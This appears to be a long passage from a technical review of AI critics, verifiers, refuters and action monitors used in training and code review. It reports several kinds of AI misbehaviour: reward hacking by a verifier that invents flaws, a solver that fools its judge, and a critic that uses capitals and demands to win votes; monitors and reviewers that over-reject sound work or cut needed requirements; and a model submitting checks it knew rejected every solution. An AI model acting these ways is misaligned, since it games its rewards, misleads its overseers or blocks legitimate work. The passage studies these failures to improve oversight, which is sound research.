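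One remedy is to divide the limit by the number of findings. For 40 findings and an overall limit of 10%, the product for each finding would have to reach 400 instead of 10, which would keep the chance of accepting any false finding below 10%. The higher threshold would also reject more real findings. Huang and colleagues mention a less strict procedure that uses the e-values to limit the average share of false claims among those accepted, but they didn't test it with POPPER.

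This method suits findings whose tests give noisy results, such as a claim that a change has made a program slower. The refuter could time both versions on several kinds of work, turn each comparison into an e-value, and stop as soon as the product of the e-values was large enough. Few bug reports need the method, because a reproducible crash is unlikely to be due to chance.

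## Training models for the opposed roles

Most of the systems described so far use instructions to give an already trained model its role. A developer can also train a model for its role, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces many outputs, a program or another model gives each one a score (the *reward*), and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The risk is *reward hacking*, in which the model learns to earn the reward in a way the designer didn't intend.

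### A verifier that could invent flaws

DeepSeek faced this risk when it trained a model to write mathematical proofs. Rewarding correct final answers wasn't enough, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and many proof problems have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes training a verifier to read a proof, list its flaws and score it. The verifier gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal error.

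Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale. If *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ the verifier's, the first version of the reward was:

- reward = *R*(format) × *R*(score), where *R*(score) = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

*R*(format) is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an expert gives a proof a score of 0 because it divides by a number that could be zero. A verifier that misses this error and objects to a correct step instead still earns the full reward if it also scores the proof 0. The loophole exists only for flawed proofs, since inventing a flaw in a sound proof lowers both *s*′ and the verifier's reward. But anyone who relied on the analysis to repair the flawed proof would fix the wrong step.

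Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a *meta-verifier*, which is in effect a refuter. It reads the proof and the verifier's analysis, then checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Experts rated a set of analyses, and training rewarded the meta-verifier for matching their ratings. Its own rating then multiplies the verifier's reward:

- reward = *R*(format) × *R*(score) × *R*(meta)

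*R*(meta) is 0 if every reported flaw is invented. It is 0.5 if only some are invented, or if the flaws are real but the analysis describes them badly or gives a score that doesn't fit them. Otherwise it is 1. The table shows the effect for a proof that deserves a score of 0.

| What the verifier reports | Verifier's score | First reward | *R*(meta) | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real flaw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
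| The real flaw and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only an invented flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No flaw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row has an *R*(meta) of 1 because the meta-verifier is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof has obvious ones. The meta-verifier checks precision, so only the score term discourages the verifier from missing flaws, and it is a weak substitute for recall. Once the verifier has found one fatal flaw, reporting a second can't raise its reward, and reporting a doubtful one could halve it. This suits a verifier that has to decide whether a proof is sound, but a code review finder trained the same way would probably learn to report only the flaws it needed to justify its verdict.

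With the meta-verifier in the reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also produced the quality figures, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it. Some of the rise could therefore come from analyses that exploit the meta-verifier's errors. Expert ratings of analyses from before and after the change would be better evidence.

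### Labelling proofs automatically

As the proofs became harder, experts needed more time to score them. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts in the last two rounds of training with this procedure:

1. The verifier analyses a proof *n* times independently.
2. Each analysis that reports a flaw goes through *m* meta-verifications. It counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
3. A program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, that score becomes the proof's label. If no analysis has reported a valid flaw, the label is 1. In any other case, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

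In an invented example with *n* = 8, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2, four analyses give a proof 1, one gives it 0.5 and three give it 0. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that scored the proof below 1 five times. It confirms the three that gave 0 in four, three and one of their checks. The first two of these are therefore valid, and the proof gets the label 0 even though half the analyses found nothing wrong. If only one had been valid, the proof would have gone to an expert or been left out. Producing the label takes eight analyses and 20 checks.

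Jain and colleagues' minority veto also let a few judges overrule the rest, but it counted their votes without checking their reasons. Here, a minority can overrule the rest only by reporting flaws that a refuter fails to refute.

Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure. A label of 1 deserves the most suspicion, because it means only that the verifier found no valid flaw in *n* attempts. If the verifier cannot detect some kind of error, all *n* analyses will miss it, and the next verifier will learn from the label that proofs containing that error are sound.

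### A proof writer that grades itself

The verifier's scores then served as the reward for training a proof generator. When the generator wrote and graded a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded the self-assessment too:

- reward = *R*(format) × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × *R*(score) × *R*(meta))

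*R*(score) now measures how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's, and *R*(meta) measures the quality of its account of the flaws. A sound proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator describes its flaws correctly and 0 if it calls the proof complete.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which newer systems have surpassed. In the search that produced its best proofs, those that fully solved a problem passed all 64 of the model's own analyses. If the analyses were independent, each would need a false-alarm rate of about 1% for a sound proof to have an even chance of passing all 64. They were not independent, since they came from one model, and the system also kept revising proofs until one passed. Still, the search would probably have failed if the verifier had often invented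 flaws.

### Debate and how it differs

The idea of training models by opposed argument goes back to *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two models argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, and each earns a reward for winning. The proposal assumes the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Guan and Hou (2026) summarise its main theoretical result in *When Debate Fails*. If both sides play perfectly, a judge that can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

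A refuter has no rival answer to defend, so it can concede that a finding is real and still have done its job, whereas a debater that concedes has lost. A review can also keep any number of findings, while a debate ends with a choice between answers. Debate training uses arguments only to produce a better model, so developers can discard them afterwards, but the purpose of a review is to produce findings.

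Early attempts to train debaters did little to improve the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report a clear gain.

### When a critic improves a judge's labels

Before training on a judge's verdicts, a developer would want to know whether a critic makes them more accurate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, without training any models. A *proposer* answered a programming problem or a grid puzzle. A critic using the same model then agreed or disagreed with the answer and argued for its position, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the proposer defended its answer with no critic.

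The table gives the change in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct answers and for recognising wrong ones. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, show how often the critic was mistaken.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's macro-F1 (points) | Wrong answers the critic endorsed | Correct answers the critic opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 27% | 5% |
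| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 22% | 1% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 51% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 37% | 16% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs. Their judges accepted fewer wrong answers, which matters in training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. The first gain is partly due to the judge's prompt, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler one. It also fell, from 14.0 points to 3.3, when the larger Qwen model was the judge, because that judge depended less on the debate. In the pairs that gained, nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

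Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checks the critic's claims. Neither condition was met in the last two pairs. The smaller gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. In one case the critic correctly warned that a program would fail if its input was zero. The judge replied that the program handled zero separately, although it contained no such code. The rule is still a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairs.

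The answer key can also be wrong. In earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate seemed to raise how often judges accepted wrong code from 30% to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to vague task descriptions and faulty tests, and later found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. In one task, both debaters counted the days from January 1 to January 10 as ten, as the description implied, and the judge agreed, but the test expected nine. Training on such tests would penalize a critic for correct answers.

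### Why critics agree too readily

In every pair, the critic was more likely to endorse a wrong answer than to oppose a correct one. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and classify the reasoning. In 85 to 100% of the mistaken endorsements sampled, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer only within it. They call this *frame inheritance*. In a separate mathematics trial, the proposer misread a question about handing out sweets and answered 300. The critic confirmed that the calculation led to 300 without checking whether the proposer had understood the question.

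Inventing an objection takes more work, because the critic has to produce a specific fault that seems to fit the evidence. This is hard in the puzzles, where several worked examples would contradict a made-up rule, but easier with code. One critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that reduced a counter, and reported a wrong result. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the faulty trace.

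The instructions may have added to the imbalance. The prompt for the programming problems described the exchange as collaborative and told the critic to agree with any reasonable solution, whereas a refuter's prompt encourages rejection. A single model assigned the labels and nobody checked them, so the percentages are also less certain than the counts in the table.

Training could target the critics' errors. A finder that adopts the author's understanding of the task misses the bugs that come from misunderstanding it. Elasky and colleagues propose rewarding critics for checkable objections, such as an input that makes the program fail. Rewarding disagreement alone would also teach them to invent objections.

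### Paying a critic to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite acted as the judge and voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

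Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed there. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

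This reward doesn't penalise the critic for making false arguments, because the critic gains from every vote it changes even when the solution is correct. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that even the restricted critic used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge recognise a catastrophic flaw. They tolerate false arguments because they keep only the solver's first answer after training.

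A team that wanted to keep the critic as a reviewer would need something like the meta-verifier's check on whether the reported flaws exist. Kenton and colleagues also tried using the known answers to reward critics. The critics learned to convince the judge, but slowly, possibly because the judge's verdicts were too erratic and too hard to change.

### A prover and an estimator that hardly learned

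A dishonest debater can split a claim into many parts and hide the error in one that is very hard to check. *Prover–estimator debate*, a 2025 proposal by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, is meant to prevent this. The *prover* divides a claim into smaller ones, and the *estimator* gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the one it thinks the estimator has misjudged most and divides it again. This repeats until a claim is simple enough for a trusted checker to decide. In theory, a dishonest prover cannot exploit an estimator whose probabilities are accurate.

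Guan and Hou tried this with small open models answering questions about long passages, using larger models as the trusted checker. They trained the prover with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. The estimator learned directly from the checker's verdicts, with a penalty of (*y* − *p*)² for each claim, where *p* is the probability it gave that the claim is true, and *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

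Neither model improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities became no more dependable. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the untrained model. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims were barely related to the original claim, and the estimator gave each a probability near 0.5.

These failures can reinforce one another. An estimator that always outputs 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 whether a claim is true or false. Because it is equally wrong about every claim, the prover gains nothing by looking for the one it has misjudged most. If the prover's claims are also incoherent, the checker's verdicts are noisy, so the estimator also has little to learn from. The rewards favour honest, well-calibrated play, but small changes in behaviour don't reliably increase the reward, and reinforcement learning depends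 on such differences in reward.

The abstract attributes the failure to strategies that exploit the estimator, but a prover that barely changed can't have learned to exploit much. The training was also very light. In the main experiment, the prover learned only on every fifth round, for at most 20 updates in 100 rounds, and the reward included a penalty for moving away from the original model. Most of the work used models with a billion parameters. Runs with three and eight billion failed too, but the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. The experiment shows that a model may learn nothing in practice from a theoretically sound reward, but it gives little evidence about whether the protocol would work with capable models.

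### Rewarding a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, start from the economics of law enforcement. (The paper is separate from *Refute-or-Promote*, whose author is also named Agarwal.) A *solver* writes a program or declines the task. An *auditor*, which is a kind of finder, either writes one test meant to expose a bug or stays silent. The researchers then run the code and the test, so an execution check does the judging. They assign a value to each joint outcome:

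| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no flag | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, flagged | 0.5 |
| Solver declines | 0.1 |
| Correct program, flagged | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, not flagged | −1.0 |

These values describe what the designer wants. They are separate from the rewards given to the solver and auditor, which the designer can adjust to steer the pair toward valuable outcomes.

A simple model shows why the two sets of rewards have to fit together. Suppose the solver gains *g* from handing in bad work, and being caught costs it *L*. The auditor earns *c* for a catch, loses *f* for a false alarm and pays *a* for each audit. Neither can do better by changing its behaviour when:

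- share of work audited = *g*/*L*
- share of work that is sound = (*c* − *a*)/(*c* + *f*)

With *g* = 0.5, *L* = 2, *c* = 1, *f* = 1 and *a* = 0.1, the auditor checks 25% of the work and 45% of the work is sound. Doubling the solver's penalty halves the audit rate to 12.5%, but the share of sound work stays at 45%. Cutting the auditor's false-alarm penalty to 0.2 raises that share to 75%. In this model, the designer improves the solver's work by changing the auditor's incentives, which economists know as a paradox of inspection games. However, training may never settle at this balance, and a real auditor can look at the work before deciding whether to flag it.

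The model also predicts that the auditor will lose its incentive to audit once most of the work is sound. If 95% of it is sound, an audit earns 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 1 − 0.1, or −1.0 points on average, so the auditor does better by stopping. This happened in one of the experiments, where fixed rewards gave the auditor 1 point for a catch, −1 for a false alarm, −2 for an unusable test and 0 for staying silent about a wrong program. Just over halfway through training, the auditor was silent 99.7% of the time.

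To avoid this, Agarwal and colleagues had a program switch between eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently led to more valuable outcomes. Both roles used a coding model with seven billion parameters. On held-out problems, wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of the solver's responses, including those in which it declined. The share stayed near 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards, or when only the solver was trained.

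Much of that improvement came from the solver declining hard problems. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it produced fewer wrong programs than the solver trained with simple fixed rewards (57% compared with 84%), but it also solved fewer problems. It chose well what to decline, since it failed 99% of those problems when the researchers forced it to attempt them.

Each method had only one training run, and the switching program may have helped less than it seems. Over 80 rounds it used each set of rewards between 8 and 11 times, about as often as random choice would, and its final estimates of their value were nearly identical. Changing the rewards regularly may have helped more than choosing which to use, and a run with random switching would test that. The auditor's contribution is uncertain too. When the researchers paired solvers and auditors from different stages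 of training, later solvers kept improving the results, but training the auditor beyond about the first quarter added little.

The paper's most useful suggestion for review systems, which it doesn't test, is to have a judge examine every flagged answer and a hidden random sample of the unflagged ones. The auditor would lose points for any error found in the sample. If the sample covers 10% of unflagged answers and the penalty is 5 points per error, an auditor loses 0.5 points on average for each wrong answer it doesn't flag, assuming the judge is reliable. Developers could train a refuter the same way, by sending a random share of the findings it rejects to a judge and penalising it for each one that turns out to be real.

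## Real findings that refuters reject

Someone has to check the findings a refuter rejected to count how many were real. Few projects do this, because the refuter is meant to save people that work. The best figures come from models that filter the alarms of *static analysers*, programs that examine code without running it and flag suspicious patterns by rule. Like finders, these analysers flag liberally, and researchers can run them on code whose bugs they already know.

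### Filtering alarms from static analysers

The OWASP Benchmark is a set of 2,740 small Java programs, of which 1,415 contain a planted vulnerability and 1,325 look similar but are safe. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, ran four analysers on it, and at least one of them flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. AI agents then decided whether each alarm was real. The best one, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, left 6.3% of the safe programs flagged.

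The same agent classified 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities (22%) as false. By the two-stage formulas, it multiplied the odds that an alarm it kept was real by about 12 but cut recall by more than a fifth. The loss varied widely by type of vulnerability.

| Kind of vulnerability | Real ones rejected |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Insecure cookies | 50.0% |
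| Trust boundary violations | 77.1% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

The last four kinds make up about a quarter of the vulnerabilities and account for roughly 290 of the 314 losses. An agent can trace an injection bug through the code by following a user's text to a database query or system command, but whether a hashing algorithm is too weak depends on outside knowledge and on what the program uses it for. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent dismissed such alarms as advice on good practice, or assumed protections that didn't exist. It also kept false alarms about weak cryptography because the programs showed error details to users, which is a real weakness but not the one the analyser had flagged.

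*QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) used the same benchmark, with Semgrep as the only analyser and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus as the filter. The filter removed 496 of 560 false alarms and only 40 of 1,273 real ones (3%). Judging by the recall figures for each category, 33 of those 40 were trust boundary violations, in which a program mixes untrusted input with trusted data. The filter rejected about 3 of 89 real alarms about weak hashing, whereas Xiong and Zhang's agent rejected 109 of 129. The two systems differ in model, prompt and tools, so it's hard to say what caused the difference, but a designer can't expect one refuter's false rejection rate for a kind of bug to hold for another refuter.

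Results on real projects are harder to score because someone has to decide which alarms are true. Xiong and Zhang took 50 alarms from open-source Java projects, and one of the two researchers labelled almost all of the alarms by hand. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which for GPT-5 cover only 48 alarms.

| Model and method | False alarms removed | Real findings rejected |
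|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands agent | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands agent | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat, single prompt | 21 of 31 | 11 of 19 |
| GPT-5, OpenHands agent | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |

GPT-5 removed the largest share of false alarms, 93%, but also rejected two thirds of the real findings. The systems in the two middle rows removed the same number of false alarms, yet one rejected two real findings and the other rejected eleven. With so few alarms, the exact rates mean little, but the share of false alarms a system removed clearly does not show how many real findings it rejected.

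In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested several filters on 433 alarms at the Chinese technology company Tencent, whose reviewers had already judged 328 false and 105 real. A plain prompt to GPT-4o removed 45% of the false alarms and 34% of the real bugs, only slightly better than discarding alarms at random. The best method, LLM4PFA, works out which conditions must hold for the program to reach the suspected bug, then has a model check whether they can all hold at once. Depending on the model, it removed 94 to 98% of the false alarms and 12 to 25% of the real bugs.

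Tencent wants to keep at least 90% of real bugs, but no version of LLM4PFA kept that many. Du and colleagues conclude that the method could replace one of the company's two rounds of manual review but not both. It might lose more real bugs in daily use, because the researchers excluded alarms that reviewers couldn't settle or that had missing code. LineVul, an older model in the same test, was 76% accurate because it labeled every alarm false.

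### More to read, more to reject

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, studied how the amount of material under review affects false rejections. Their checker is a monitor that reads the actions an agent plans to take, such as refunding a purchase, and approves or rejects them before they happen. They score it by *informedness*:

- informedness = catch rate − false rejection rate

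The catch rate is the share of bad plans the monitor rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound plans it rejects. For a refuter, informedness is *b* − *a*, the share of false findings it rejects minus the share of real findings it rejects. A monitor that rejects everything or approves everything scores 0, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

Han and colleagues took correct sequences of actions and made a copy of each with one wrong action, such as cancelling another customer's order. The monitor read the last one, two, three, five or eight actions of each version, always ending with the action that differed. These are the results for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on customer service tasks for a shop:

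| Actions reviewed at once | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.346 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.602 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.347 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.108 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 |

All six monitors did best when reviewing one or two actions at a time, both on the shop tasks and on a second set of tasks involving several apps. Reviewing eight at a time looks best only if catch rate is the sole measure. Even Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model with an informedness of 0.953 on single actions in the shop, rejected every eight-action plan, sound or not.

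The grounds for rejection changed as well. When Llama reviewed only a few actions, its objections were mostly that a detail was wrong, such as an item that didn't match the request. On long plans, a smaller Qwen model's main objection was that something couldn't be verified. This was correct because the agent had not yet carried out the actions, so their results didn't exist. When Han and colleagues supplied the results from a correct run, Llama's false rejection rate on eight actions fell from 93.5% to 29.0% and its informedness rose to 0.490. Padding the plans with irrelevant text had no such effect. The shop figures come from only 31 sound plans, and in the tasks with several apps the missing results explained just 38% of the rise in false rejections.

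A refuter that receives a batch of findings without the test output that supports them is in much the same position. It would probably do better if it received one finding at a time, along with everything that finding relies on.

It also helps if the refuter can answer that it doesn't know. In another experiment by Xiong and Zhang, on 50 alarms from C and C++ projects, an agent with full access removed 21 of 22 false alarms and rejected one of 28 real findings. When they stopped it from opening other files, it answered "unknown" on 26 alarms that it had previously judged correctly, and it rejected no real findings. Similarly, when Han and colleagues' monitors could defer, many of their rejections of long plans became deferrals, although they got no better at telling good plans from bad.

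### Checks that no correct answer can pass

Most of the false rejections in *VerifierBench* come from checking programs that reject every attempt at a task. *VerifierBench* ran checking programs written by 19 models against nearly 5,000 valid and invalid solutions. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21 to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79 to 96% of the invalid ones. Those from GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, accepted 67% and rejected 95%.

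Small oversights caused many of these errors. For one banking task, Astra wrote a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the rules allowed. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the program rejected them all. For a shopping task, Astra identified office products with a list of keywords that didn't include headphones, with the same result.

The models could test their programs before submitting them. Eight of the 16 faulty Astra programs inspected had passed the model's own tests, but those tests used only solutions that fitted the mistaken assumption. The other eight had never accepted a correct solution, and the model submitted them anyway. More reasoning effort hardly changed the overall score. In one setup, it led the model to use up its 20 trial runs on 77 of 127 tasks, up from 4, often before it had tested the finished program.

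A review system could guard against such failures by giving the refuter a few past findings that maintainers have confirmed. If the refuter rejects all of them, the system should ignore its other rejections. These findings need to cover several kinds of bug, because a refuter may judge injection bugs well and still reject nearly every report of weak hashing.

Technical faults can also guarantee rejection. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof on an open problem about error-correcting codes. Three verifiers from different developers had to approve a proof unanimously. If a verifier's reply was unreadable, or its provider returned an error, the system recorded a rejection. This happened to the Claude verifier in 10 of 12 votes, so even a correct proof would have failed those votes. The runs finished normally, and their output did not distinguish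 technical faults from mathematical objections.

Much rarer faults would still matter under that rule. If each of three verifiers independently fails to reply 5% of the time, 14% of sound proofs will fail for that reason alone.

Accepting an attempt on a single approval would have been worse. In three of the votes, the Gemini verifier approved an attempt that claimed to solve the open problem, while the GPT verifier rejected it. No expert has ruled on the three attempts, but Xu and colleagues report no progress on the problem. They recommend recording a missing verdict as an abstention and alerting the operator at once. The system could then query the verifier again.

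Ameen and colleagues' filter has the opposite default and keeps every finding in a batch if the model's reply is missing or malformed. This happened to 10 to 15 of about 122 batches, mostly because of network trouble. The default is sensible there because the worst outcome is that a person reads some false alarms. The same default would have let an unchecked proof through in Xu and colleagues' system.

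### Cutting what was needed

A reviewer that challenges everything can also remove necessary parts of the work itself. *TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, 2026) describes a system in which DeepSeek V4 Pro writes a technical document and two other models criticise it, one as a "devil's advocate" and the other as a "proposal destroyer". When the writer rejects a suggestion, a model that didn't make the suggestion settles the dispute.

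Compared with DeepSeek working alone, the full system scored 27.6% higher on a security audit, 20.8% higher on code and 15.6% higher on a software design, an average gain of 21.3%. It made almost no difference on a proposal review. On requirements analysis, where the document had to cover everything the client asked for, the system scored 7.5% lower, and the rating for completeness dropped from 4.4 to 2.8 out of ten. The reviewers had recommended cuts, such as removing a module for real-time sentiment analysis. Zhou and colleagues then told one reviewer to look for missing requirements instead, which reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it.

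The experiment had only five tasks and ran each version five times per task. The main scorer, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had also written the documents. A second scorer, which had served as one of the reviewers, put the overall gain at 2.7%, compared with the main scorer's 10.1%. The reviewers read only the first 3,000 characters of each document, so they may have recommended cuts without seeing how the parts fitted together. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an instruction to challenge and simplify harms work that has to be complete, though the claim is plausible.

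### Checkers that lean towards accepting

Many checkers have the opposite fault and reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to reward models in training. Rules that compare an answer with a key mostly err in this way. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, usually rejected because of differences in language, format or notation. Language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers, which fits the agreeableness bias that Jain and colleagues found.

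On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, so a lenient judge may still reject a good deal of correct work. A stricter model, AceMath-7B-RM, which NVIDIA trained to score mathematical answers, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

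Mistakes can also be concentrated on hard problems, which an average rate doesn't show. In another study in the survey, a verifier rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. If refuters behave the same way, the real bugs they reject are mostly subtle ones, which people are also least likely to find on their own.

### Requiring evidence for a rejection

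Requiring the refuter to justify each rejection, an obvious remedy, can increase wrong rejections. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked models whether short programs met their descriptions. When GPT-4o had to answer only yes or no, it rejected 43 of 164 correct programs in one set. When it also had to explain each "no" and supply a corrected program, it rejected 120, but the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from four to zero. Other models reacted less strongly. Gemini 2.0 Flash's false rejection rate on the same programs, for example, rose from 25.6% to 34.1%.

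Perhaps a model that expects to write an explanation and a fix looks harder for something to fix. Across all the models, 48% of the explanations for wrong rejections broadly claimed that the program's logic was faulty, often without giving an input that would make it fail. Han and colleagues' stricter instructions required a rejection to name a specific fault and didn't count missing information as one, but the monitors still rejected most of the long, sound plans.

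A stated reason is therefore useful only if something other than the refuter can check it. Jin and Chen propose running the original program and the model's corrected version on the same tests. If the original passes, the tests don't support the rejection. If a refuter's reason can't be tested, the system could rank the finding lower instead of deleting it.

### Checking a sample of the rejections

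People can also read a random sample of what the refuter rejects, but the result is easy to misread. In the ten-defect example, the refuter rejects 30 findings, of which 1.2 are real on average. Only 4% of its rejections are mistakes, even though it loses 15% of the real findings. To get from one figure to the other, let *q* be the share of sampled rejections that turn out to be real, *N* the number of rejections and *K* the number of real findings that the refuter kept:

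- share of real findings lost = *qN*/(*qN* + *K*)

With *q* = 0.04, *N* = 30 and *K* = 6.8, this gives 1.2/8, or 15%.

A 10% sample of one such review would contain three rejections, and about eight times in nine, none of them would be mistaken. A project therefore has to pool samples from many reviews. Even 75 sampled rejections with no mistakes would be barely enough to show, with 95% confidence, that *q* is below 4%.

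The sample can be smaller if it concentrates on the kinds of finding that the refuter handles worst. Once a project has identified them, it can leave them unfiltered. On the OWASP Benchmark, doing this for the four worst kinds would have cut the number of real vulnerabilities rejected by Xiong and Zhang's filter from 314 to about 25, while still removing at least 70% of the false alarms. However, those four kinds were chosen after the results were known. Ameen and colleagues' filter did badly on only one of them, so each project would have to draw up its own list.

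Sampling can also improve training. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of a rule's rejections to a small verifier, estimates how often the rule is wrong, and uses that estimate to correct the rewards. When the rule's mistakes depended on the answer's format, this raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. Another study found that the correction failed when the answer key contained the kind of wrong answers the model tended to give.

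### A second look at what the refuter rejects

Sampling measures the loss but recovers only the findings that happen to be in the sample. To recover more, someone has to recheck every rejection. At Tencent, one human reviewer examines each alarm and another re-examines those the first called false. Gupta and Joshi describe an automatic equivalent for training called TinyV, a small verifier that rechecks an answer only when a rule rejects it. It improved the trained models' scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The number of wrong answers it let through is unknown.

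In code review, the second reader could be an agent told to confirm the finding. One such agent kept the lcms2 flaw from being discarded in Agarwal's campaign, but the idea still lacks a controlled test.

Its value would depend on how strict the agent is, because the rejected findings in the ten-defect example include 24 false ones for each real one. If the agent restores 60% of the real findings and 5% of the false ones, it brings back an average of 0.72 real findings and 1.44 false ones. Recall rises from 0.68 to 0.75, and precision falls from 0.68 to 0.62. Two extra false alarms for each recovered defect is worthwhile for security bugs. If the agent instead restored 25% of the false findings, it would add ten false alarms for each recovered defect.

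Accepting false findings is a real danger, since a model told to confirm a bug may well report success whether or not the bug exists. Requiring a working demonstration would exclude most false findings, but it would also exclude real bugs that are hard to trigger in a test.

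## What deployed code review systems do

Companies that deploy AI code reviewers have mostly chosen to miss some bugs rather than raise many false alarms. OpenAI uses one trained model to select what to report. Anthropic and Cloudflare run several finders at once and filter the findings before engineers see them.

### One reviewer set for precision

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. They argue that engineers bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, so they put precision first and accepted somewhat lower recall. The expected benefit of showing a finding should outweigh its expected cost:

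- value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a crash before release saves 120 minutes of work, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of harm by distracting the author and making later comments less credible. On average, reporting a finding with a 50% chance of being real is worth 60 − 10 − 10 = 40 minutes. At 20% it is worth −2 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. The table gives the break-even chance for this crash and for two smaller problems, with the same checking time and false-alarm harm.

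| Problem | Minutes saved if real | Chance needed to justify a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 120 | 21% |
| Misleading error message | 15 | 86% |
| Typo in a code comment | 5 | Never worth showing |

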